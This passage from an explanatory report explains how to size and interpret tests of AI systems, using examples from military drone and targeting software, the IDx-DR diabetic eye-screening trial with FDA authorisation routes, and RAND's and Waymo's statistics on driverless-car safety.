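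One such habit is to treat a test as too small for statistics and report only the raw result. The National Research Council panel noted in 1998 that operational test results were typically reported as averages and percentages, and recommended that each come with a confidence interval. The plus-or-minus error bar is unreliable in small samples, but the exact binomial method remains valid. For ten successes in ten trials, it gives an upper confidence bound of about 26% on the failure rate, so a system that fails a quarter of the time could produce the same result. For 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. Both raw results are "100% success", so a reader needs the number of trials or the interval to tell them apart, and this information matters most when the test is small.

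The panel gave the example of a missile with an estimated hit rate of 85% and a 95% interval from 65% to 92%. Given that interval, the buyer has to consider whether a missile that hits 65% of the time would still be worth having. If not, the buyer needs more trials.

Ten trials can be enough for some decisions. Suppose troops already have a drone that mislabels 30% of vehicles in the same conditions. If the new drone labels ten out of ten correctly, the 26% upper bound on its error rate is good evidence that it is better, and Hegseth's argument for speed holds. If the old drone mislabels only 5%, ten correct labels are weak evidence about which is better. Small tests also give stronger evidence for rejecting a system than for approving one. A system with a 5% failure rate would fail three or more of ten trials only about 1% of the time, so three failures are strong evidence that a system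 does not meet a 5% limit. Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by recording continuous measures or by using a sequential design, as in the drone test.

Another difficulty, which the panel itself described, is that sometimes neither earlier tests nor similar systems supply the data needed to set a sample size. The drone calculation, for instance, assumed that recognition distances have a standard deviation of 300 metres. For a truly new system, nobody would know this figure in advance.

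Some plans do not need it. The 299 failure-free trials that support a 1% limit follow from the limit and the confidence level alone. For a success rate, the variance of a single trial is p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Testers who want to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points can use this worst case:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If the true rate is far from 50%, the estimate will be more precise than they planned.

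For continuous measures, the panel recommended a cheap, operationally realistic preliminary test. Suppose ten early drone flights under the same conditions give a standard deviation of 300 metres. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 206 to 548 metres. To detect a 300-metre loss of range with 80% power, the testers would need eight runs in each half of the design if the true standard deviation were at the low end of that interval, and 53 if it were at the high end. They could plan for a cautious value, such as the 80% upper confidence bound of about 390 metres, which requires 27 runs in each half. The preliminary test leaves considerable uncertainty about the sample size, but far less than having no data. It may also reveal a faulty camera before the expensive flights begin.

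The panel relayed an even cheaper method, suggested by the statistician J. Stuart Hunter, in which the planners guess the results before the test. Their guesses show which conditions they expect to matter and how much variation they expect, which gives a first idea of the test's power.

Data that people call missing may also exist elsewhere. The panel listed several possible sources, including the system being replaced, similar components, training exercises and contractors' tests. Planners of the Longbow Apache helicopter test scheduled 320 trials at night and 256 during the day. The panel thought they should have moved even more trials to the night, because the difference between the new and old helicopters probably varied much more then. Testers who want a Bayesian analysis but have little evidence for a prior can choose a deliberately conservative prior, as researchers have done for driverless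 cars.

### Too many situations and too many versions

No test can cover every input to a learned model. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, say it is impossible to test each input to systems that keep learning in service. They conclude that testers need rules for when to test again.

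A large input space doesn't by itself require a large sample. If testers draw 299 situations at random from the operational profile and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, whether the profile contains a million situations or infinitely many. The National Research Council panel recommended this kind of usage-based testing for software. It had found that at least one military service was spending its operational test resources on checking individual lines of code, which is useful during development but doesn't show whether the software is fit for its intended use.

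Random trials can miss rare situations, such as a vehicle under a camouflage net, so testers should sample these separately and weight the results by the operational profile. But an enemy who discovers that nets fool the software may use them on every vehicle, which would make the old weights wrong. For a weapon, testers should therefore report the results for each likely countermeasure as well as the weighted average.

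The speed at which AI changes affects policy more directly. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) approve of removing old barriers and agree that constant change has made it obsolete to test a system once and use it indefinitely. But they argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI excludes the models subject to the 30-day deadline.

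A failure probability measured on last month's model may be wrong for this month's, which is a reason to make tests quicker to repeat. Thirty days is a fair amount of time to test software that testers can run automatically. At 100 scored trials a day, a team can complete the 2,995 trials needed to support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure probability, provided that none fails.

Lanus and colleagues base the testing schedule on how often the system changes. For a system that stays fixed, one test at the end of development may be enough. A system that its developers update periodically needs testing at fixed intervals, and if those intervals are longer than the time between updates, faulty versions will go undetected. A system that learns continuously needs near-continuous monitoring, with a baseline for normal behaviour and a trigger for new tests. Testers must keep a long enough history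 to recognise slow drift.

Comparing two versions on the same inputs also saves effort. Suppose the testers run the old and new versions of the drone's software on the same 3,000 images. The new version misses 12 images that the old one got right, and gets three right that the old one missed. The other 2,985 images do not help tell the versions apart. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to three would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the testers have reason to suspect that the update made the software worse. They should keep the images secret from the developers and add new ones regularly, since developers can learn something about a secret set even from repeated pass-or-fail results.

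### Prototypes and developers' own tests

A prototype will change before it enters service, so a precise estimate of its failure probability may be out of date within weeks. That is a good reason to postpone an expensive final test, but only until troops start to depend on the prototype. DOT&E's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track and other rapid prototyping efforts to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. The fast track exists to put equipment into the field, so a programme can put troops at risk even if its title calls it a "prototype".

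The number of uses and the harm each failure could cause are better guides. After ten clean runs, a failure probability of 26% remains possible. A system that bad would fail about five times in 20 supervised flights over a test range, which may be acceptable if someone is ready to take over, but it would fail about 2,600 times in 10,000 missions. The buyer can therefore allow a small number of prototypes under restrictions, record each flight as a further trial, and lift the restrictions in steps as the upper bound on the failure probability falls. These flights are evidence only about the version that flew them, and if the restrictions keep the drone out of haze, they provide no evidence about how it performs in haze.

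Buyers can also use the developer's tests. According to GAO's 2025 audit, contractors carry out part of the developmental testing, and a programme's own test officials may run tests or review the contractor's data. Hegseth relied on a related idea when he called some of DOT&E's functions redundant in his memorandum. Discarding a developer's 5,000 trials and starting again would be wasteful. The National Research Council panel recommended that testers consider combining contractors' data with operational test results, but it warned against simply adding the trials together. Developers often test in conditions very different from those of actual use.

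They also have an interest in the result, and the service that wants the weapon may too. According to Defense News, Congress put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. With AI, outsiders may be unable to check the developer's work at all. In GAO's 2026 survey, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent said that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, a tester cannot rule out that the developer trained the model on the same examples used to test it.

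A small independent test can show whether the developer's figure is badly wrong. Suppose the developer reports a failure rate of 2%, and the government's testers draw 30 situations from the operational profile. If the developer is right, the chance of three or more failures is only about 2%, so the buyer should halt the sale until someone explains such a result. Zero failures would be reassuring but would not confirm the 2% figure, because the upper bound from 30 clean trials is 9.5%. To rely on the 2% figure, the buyer needs the developer's full records, including the version tested, the conditions of each trial, and any excluded trials.

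### The operator as a safeguard

In many military AI systems, a person decides whether to act on the model's output. GAO describes Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, as software that finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The model may seem to need less testing because the analysts are expected to catch its mistakes.

Operators will surely catch some errors. If the drone's software mislabels 2% of vehicles and the operator notices 90% of these errors, only 0.2% of labels are wrong and unnoticed. But someone has to measure that 90%, and it must apply to the errors the software actually makes. Conditions that are difficult for a camera are often difficult for people too. Suppose the operator notices 95% of wrong labels in clear air and 40% in haze. In a test with one hazy scene in ten, the operator will catch about 90% overall. If half of the software's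 errors occur in haze, the operator catches only about 68% of them, and the share of labels that are wrong and unnoticed rises to 0.65%, about three times as high.

People also defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models make it worse, because they present recommendations fluently and with precise coordinates. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. One team checking them in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each. More reviewers could have spent longer on each target, but in either case a catch rate measured in a quiet laboratory is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers would catch.

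Testers can measure how often operators catch errors by planting known errors among the system's outputs. If operators miss five out of 50, the observed miss rate is 10% and its 95% upper confidence bound is about 20%. Even if the software's error rate were known to be exactly 2%, up to 0.4% of labels could be wrong and go unnoticed. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, and operators should have their normal workload and not know when an error is coming. Testers should also count how often operators reject correct labels, since an operator who rejects every label would catch every error.

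Experts who review a design before the first trial may notice that a camera will ice over, or that the test plan includes no woodland at night. They are less able to tell whether a learned model fails once in 100 uses or once in 1,000, because they cannot work out the failure rate from its parameters. Expert review also requires people who know the subject, and DOT&E's staff told GAO that the cuts had left gaps in their expertise, including in electronic warfare.

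### Matching the test to the risk

Not every system needs 2,995 trials, and the TRAITES framework of Lanus and colleagues aims to match testing to risk. Its users list what could go wrong at each phase of a system's life, from poisoned training data to harmful updates after deployment. They also consider the type of problem, the learning algorithm and how the model interacts with people and other equipment, then choose test methods for each risk. They start with the ordinary tests of hardware and software, then test the learned model, the model within the whole system and its human team, and later changes. Testers concentrate on whatever is new and use established methods for the rest.

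The framework does not prescribe a number of trials, but the zero-failure calculation can supply one. The table assumes three uses of the same image-recognition software, each processing 1,000 images a year. The tolerable failure counts are invented for illustration.

| Use | Tolerable failures a year | Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
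| Sorting archive photographs | 100 | 10% | 29 |
| Pointing out vehicles to an analyst | 10 | 1% | 299 |
| Labelling targets for an attack | 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The second column is the hard part because someone has to decide how many failures are tolerable, and a service that wants a weapon quickly has an incentive to describe the weapon's use as low-risk. An independent office such as DOT&E can challenge that description if it has the staff.

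Sometimes it is best to have no planned trials. Early in development, engineers want to find and repair faults, and they do this best by testing where they expect trouble. They fly the drone into low sun, try unusual vehicles, and change the software after each failure. These tests can't provide a failure probability, because the engineers choose difficult situations and the system keeps changing, but nobody needs one at that stage. If a fault appears in 10% of runs under some condition, 22 such runs have about a 90% chance of revealing it at least once, and one appearance may be enough to start a repair.

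The engineers should still record the software version, conditions and outcome of each run, so that others can reproduce the failures and later planners can use the data. Before anyone quotes a failure rate or lets troops rely on the drone, the testers should freeze the software and test it in new situations drawn from the operational profile. The earlier runs cannot replace these tests, even if the last 50 had no failures, because the engineers adjusted the software until it passed them.

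## The IDx-DR eye-screening trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. A family doctor with the system can test patients during an ordinary visit and refer those who need a specialist.

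*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

### Patients, cameras and graders

From January to July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices in the United States. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software either rejected the pictures for poor quality or reported whether the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which doctors consider treatment.

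The researchers scored these outputs against a reference standard, a verdict that they could treat as the truth. A certified photographer took a second set of pictures with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measured the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. An ordinary eye examination would have been a much weaker standard, because in earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists had detected on average 33%, 34% or 73% of cases.

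IDx could not adjust the software during the trial. An outside firm locked it beforehand, held the results and denied IDx access to both until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results before then.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy and 621 did not. The software detected 173 of the 198, giving a sensitivity of 87.4%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a test detects, which the drone's testers called recall. The software cleared 556 of the other 621, giving a specificity of 89.5%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a test clears. The trial's official estimates came from a statistical model and differ slightly. Sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and specificity was 90.7%, with an interval from 88.3% to 92.7%.

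An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a set of images in the laboratory, so the share of missed patients was about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a drop. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same images that the software analyzed, whereas the Wisconsin readers in the trial had better images than the software did. The trial's patients were also less selected, and its photographs were taken by novices.

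### The hypothesis under test

Abràmoff and colleagues reported that the system exceeded a sensitivity goal of 85%. The estimate was above 85%, but the lower end of its interval was 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be below that goal. The trial still counted as a success because its formal test used a lower threshold.

Before the trial, the researchers wrote down a null hypothesis, the claim that the data would have to refute. For sensitivity, it was that the true value is below 75%, and for specificity that it is below 77.5%. They would reject each only if the result would have had at most a 2.5% chance of arising at that limit. In practice, this means that the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval must lie above the limit, and 81.8% is above 75%. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the researchers assumed when they calculated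 how many patients they needed. For sensitivity and 85% power, the calculation is

n = [1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 149

diseased patients. The same formula for specificity, with 90% power, gives the 682 patients without the disease that the plan required. The trial would succeed only if it rejected both null hypotheses, so a system that fell short on either measure had at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A system that performed exactly as assumed had roughly a three in four chance.

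The choice of null hypothesis greatly affects what the result proves. With 198 diseased patients, the software could have passed the sensitivity test by detecting 161 of them, or 81%. The chance of detecting 173 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000 if the true sensitivity were 75%, but about 1 in 5 if it were 85%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity exceeds 75% but weak evidence that it exceeds 85%. The trial does support the claim that specificity exceeds 82.5%, because the whole interval for specificity lies above that value.

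Abràmoff and colleagues wrote that the hypotheses reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. Expected enrolment is a weak reason, because the limit should depend on how much harm a missed patient suffers. But the researchers fixed the limits in advance, so they could not choose easier ones after seeing the results.

### Why diseased patients set the precision

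Only diseased patients provide information about sensitivity. With 25 missed patients, the usual approximation works reasonably well, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.874 × 0.126 / 198) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The formula uses the number of diseased patients rather than the total enrolment of 900, so another 1,000 healthy patients would have made the estimate of specificity more precise but left this margin unchanged. To halve the margin, the researchers would have needed four times as many diseased patients, or 792. To show with 80% power that a system with a true sensitivity of 87.4% exceeds 85%, they would have needed about 1,660 diseased patients. If about 24% of participants had the disease, as in the trial, that would have required enrolling nearly 7,000 people.

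The plan therefore allowed for enrichment, the deliberate recruitment of people more likely to have the disease. Partway through the trial, a statistician who could not see the results switched recruitment towards patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of the 319 analysed patients who joined this way, 32% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other 500.

Enrichment can make the measured sensitivity too high for ordinary patients, because high-risk patients may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The researchers corrected the specificity for enrichment but had not planned to correct the sensitivity. They found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed patients they could easily have overlooked a moderate one. Enrichment also raises the share of positive results that are correct. This share was 73% in the trial,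 but it would be about 48% in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease.

Only 16 patients in the trial had proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced and dangerous form. The software detected all of them, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for such patients is 17%.

According to its decision summary, available as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA accepted the risk of missed patients partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and patients return for more tests. Two tests would miss only 1.6% of diseased patients if their errors were independent, but they may not be. In a separate study reported in the summary, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and 23 patients got the same result every time the software could read the images. The software would probably miss the same eye again a week later. A test a year later helps mainly because the disease may have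 become easier to see.

### Missing patients and unreadable images

Of the 900 patients, 892 completed all procedures, but the main analysis excluded 73 of these. The Wisconsin centre had not completed a grade for 40 of them. The other 33 had a grade, but the software rejected their images. (The FDA's summary gives these figures in one passage and 35 and 38 in another.) The 73 were not a random sample, since almost half had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of the patients in the analysis.

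Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case for the 40 patients without a grade by assuming that the software was wrong about every one. This reduced sensitivity to 80.7%, which implies that about 16 of the 40 had received a negative result and were counted as missed cases. Of the 33 patients with rejected images, ten had more than mild retinopathy. These ten count as missed if the clinic sends patients with rejected images home, but not if it refers them to a specialist. The table shows how much these choices change the results, with lower limits from the exact binomial method.

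| Treatment of the missing patients | Diseased patients detected or referred | Sensitivity | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 73 | 173 of 198 | 87% | 82% |
| Refer patients with rejected images | 183 of 208 | 88% | 83% |
| Send patients with rejected images home | 173 of 208 | 83% | 77% |
| Assume the worst for the 40 without a grade | 173 of about 214 | 81% | 75% |
| Assume the worst and send rejected patients home | 173 of about 224 | 77% | 71% |

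Abràmoff and colleagues calculated an interval of 76.7% to 84.2% for their worst case and concluded that it still ruled out the null hypothesis. The exact method gives a wider interval that only just reaches 75%, so their conclusion barely holds. The conclusion fails in the last row. It is very unlikely that all 40 guesses would be wrong, but the calculation shows that the result depends on some assumption about missing patients. For rejected images, the FDA's instructions tell clinics to retest or refer every patient without a result.

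### Why most AI devices need no such trial

By June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). Of these, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The law does not require independent clinical evidence for every such device. IDx-DR had no equivalent, so IDx used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which accounted for 21 authorisations.

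A De Novo device can later serve as the basis for 510(k) clearances. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants opened categories in which the FDA then cleared 181 more devices. The agency can set conditions for a whole category. For retinal software like IDx-DR, it requires clinical data with confidence intervals. Manufacturers also may not treat several images from one patient as independent without a good reason.

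A patient trial would be excessive for some AI-enabled devices, such as a scanner that uses a model only to reduce noise. But outsiders often cannot tell what testing took place. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. The summaries gave no sample size for 53% of the devices. Only 53 devices (8%) had prospective data, meaning data collected for the study itself and not taken from old records. About 9% had separate results for groups such as women or older patients. The median sample size, where given, was 300. If a quarter of 300 people had the disease, the margin of error for a sensitivity near 87% would be almost eight percentage points.

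More recent reviews found similar gaps. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for subgroups, and three measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The reviewers found the registrations through links on the FDA's 510(k) pages, so they probably missed some trials. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covered 545 validation studies of commercial radiology software, of which 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the software's performance in it.

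It is harder to establish whether weaker evidence leads to worse devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. Only 43 devices were recalled, and the groups differed in other ways, such as whether the product included hardware. After adjustment for these differences, devices with missing information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is consistent with no difference.

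### Current guidance and planned updates

The FDA's general recommendations for AI-enabled devices are still in draft. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was published in January 2025 and covers the evidence for an application and the management of a device throughout its life. In October 2026 the agency made the final version a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans draft guidance on generative AI, on which it invited comments in August (FDA, 2026). Even final guidance does not bind manufacturers.

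The FDA does have final guidance for planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can describe future changes to its software in the original application, along with the tests each changed version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised this plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Other significant changes may still need a new application. A test result applies to only one version of the software, and the plan is a practical way to deal with this if the tests are demanding and the test data are new. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 16.7% of the AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 reported having such a plan.

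The FDA cleared later versions of IDx-DR through the 510(k) route. For one update, the company stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance, according to Innolitics. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that for version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, the company ran the new software on data from the 2017 trial and found a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the data saved effort, but the data were no longer hidden from the developers. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight primary care practices, which the company paid for to test a successor with a handheld camera.

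### The system in ordinary use

The largest difference between the trial and later use has been the number of patients without a result. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain a full set of images for 133 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 438. Of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, 183 received a result, and the software detected the disease in 165 of them. Its sensitivity was 90% among those with a result and 53% among all 313.

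A clinic that also referred everyone without a result would send 295 of the 313 diseased patients (94%) to a specialist. In total, it would refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, so the system would avoid fewer than half of the specialist examinations. Image quality therefore affects the cost of screening as well as its safety.

The German staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils. In the US trial, operators gave drops after three failed attempts, and 24% of patients needed them. Without the drops, the system might have rejected about as many patients in the US as it did in Germany. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at the same German hospital during part of the same period, so the two German studies are not independent. The software could analyse only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 millimetres.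 Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, and those with rejected images were 61. Practice also helped, as a medical student's share of rejected images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

The reference standard also affects the results. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a study of Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. The two sets used different thresholds to separate mild from more serious disease. Sensitivity should therefore be reported with the reference standard used to measure it.

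Detection helps patients only if they then see a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes a randomised trial in which 25 young people received a positive result from the system, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. In the control group, which received conventional referrals, 22% did. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because people who have just learned they may have eye disease have a stronger reason to go than people with a routine referral.

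## Driverless taxis from the RAND calculation to Waymo's record

In early 2016 nobody could say whether driverless cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND Corporation, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

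### The miles needed

Kalra and Paddock began with a zero-failure test that counts miles instead of trials. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one, the fleet must drive this far without a death:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

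Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes longer still. If H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's, the distance needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is

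n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]² ≈ 11.3 billion miles

The expected number of deaths over that distance is about 124 for human drivers and about 99 for the fleet. The fleet's number would typically vary by about ten by chance alone, so a shorter test could easily miss the difference. The table also gives Kalra and Paddock's results for injuries and crashes, which are far more common.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
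|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release, at least for deaths and injuries. They called for other methods, such as simulation, and for pilot studies and regulations that could change as evidence came in. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then. They also considered their figures optimistic because they treated the rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although deaths had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

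The distances shrink quickly if the improvement is large. If a fleet reduced reported injuries by 80%, about 8 million miles would be enough to show that it was better than human drivers. Showing the same improvement for deaths would still take about 580 million miles.

### Evidence gathered after release

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver that year. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound from so few miles is about 4,000 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, too high to show that the cars were safe. Waymo therefore had to base its case for release on other evidence, including simulated crashes.

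The small scale limited the possible harm. If the cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a death in 74,000 miles would still have been under 1%. Waymo then expanded in steps, to 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. This resembles the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended, though the public shared the risk while the evidence accumulated.

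By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) announced the results on 24 September, and they were still its latest in late November. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
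|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The total distance is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation required a record without a single death.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The middle column of the table is the benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes local human drivers would have had over the same distance. To calculate it, Waymo takes police crash reports and official mileage data for the areas where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there.

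This weighting can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8, but if Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. The drone's testers weighted their results by the operational profile for the same reason.

The human mileage data are annual averages, so the published benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks that adjust for it.

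Waymo also has to count crashes in the same unit for its own cars and for human drivers. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile. The choice of unit matters because police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

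The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, whereas driverless car companies must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. Waymo therefore divides the human rate of injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.57 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The true correction may differ from city to city, and Waymo does not give a confidence interval for it. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if some of those crashes also go unreported for human drivers, the reductions in the table are too small.

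The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars, so it can show whether Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, but not whether they would crash less than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Newer cars alone explain little of the gap. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021.

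### Intervals for a ratio of rates

A reduction of 82% means that the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is 0.18. Both rates are estimates, and Waymo calculates an interval for their ratio with a method that combines them in one binomial problem. Suppose Waymo has x crashes in m miles and human drivers have y crashes in M miles. If the ratio of the two rates is θ, the chance that any one of these x + y crashes is Waymo's is

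π = θm / (θm + M)

Waymo finds limits for π with the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson, as if it had seen x "failures" in x + y trials. It then converts each limit back into a ratio:

θ = (M/m) × π / (1 − π)

The human benchmark includes so many crashes that almost all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from Waymo's count. Waymo illustrated this with an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The human benchmark covered 17.8 billion miles, but a benchmark of 100 million miles would have given almost the same interval.

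The benchmark predicts 58 serious crashes and three occurred, which gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 85% to 99%. For the 183 injury crashes, the interval is about 79% to 85%. These intervals reflect only random variation in crash counts, so the true reduction could lie outside them if the benchmark is wrong.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied Waymo's approach separately to different types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%. In Waymo's latest data, the reduction for rear-end injury crashes is only 48%. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which Waymo's software can do less to prevent.

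### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, handled unreported crashes in the opposite way to Waymo. They left the human figures unchanged and removed minor crashes from the driverless figures.

Three researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash, as when a car scraped its underside on the way into a car park. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, counting every "maybe" as a yes. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any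 case on which they did not.

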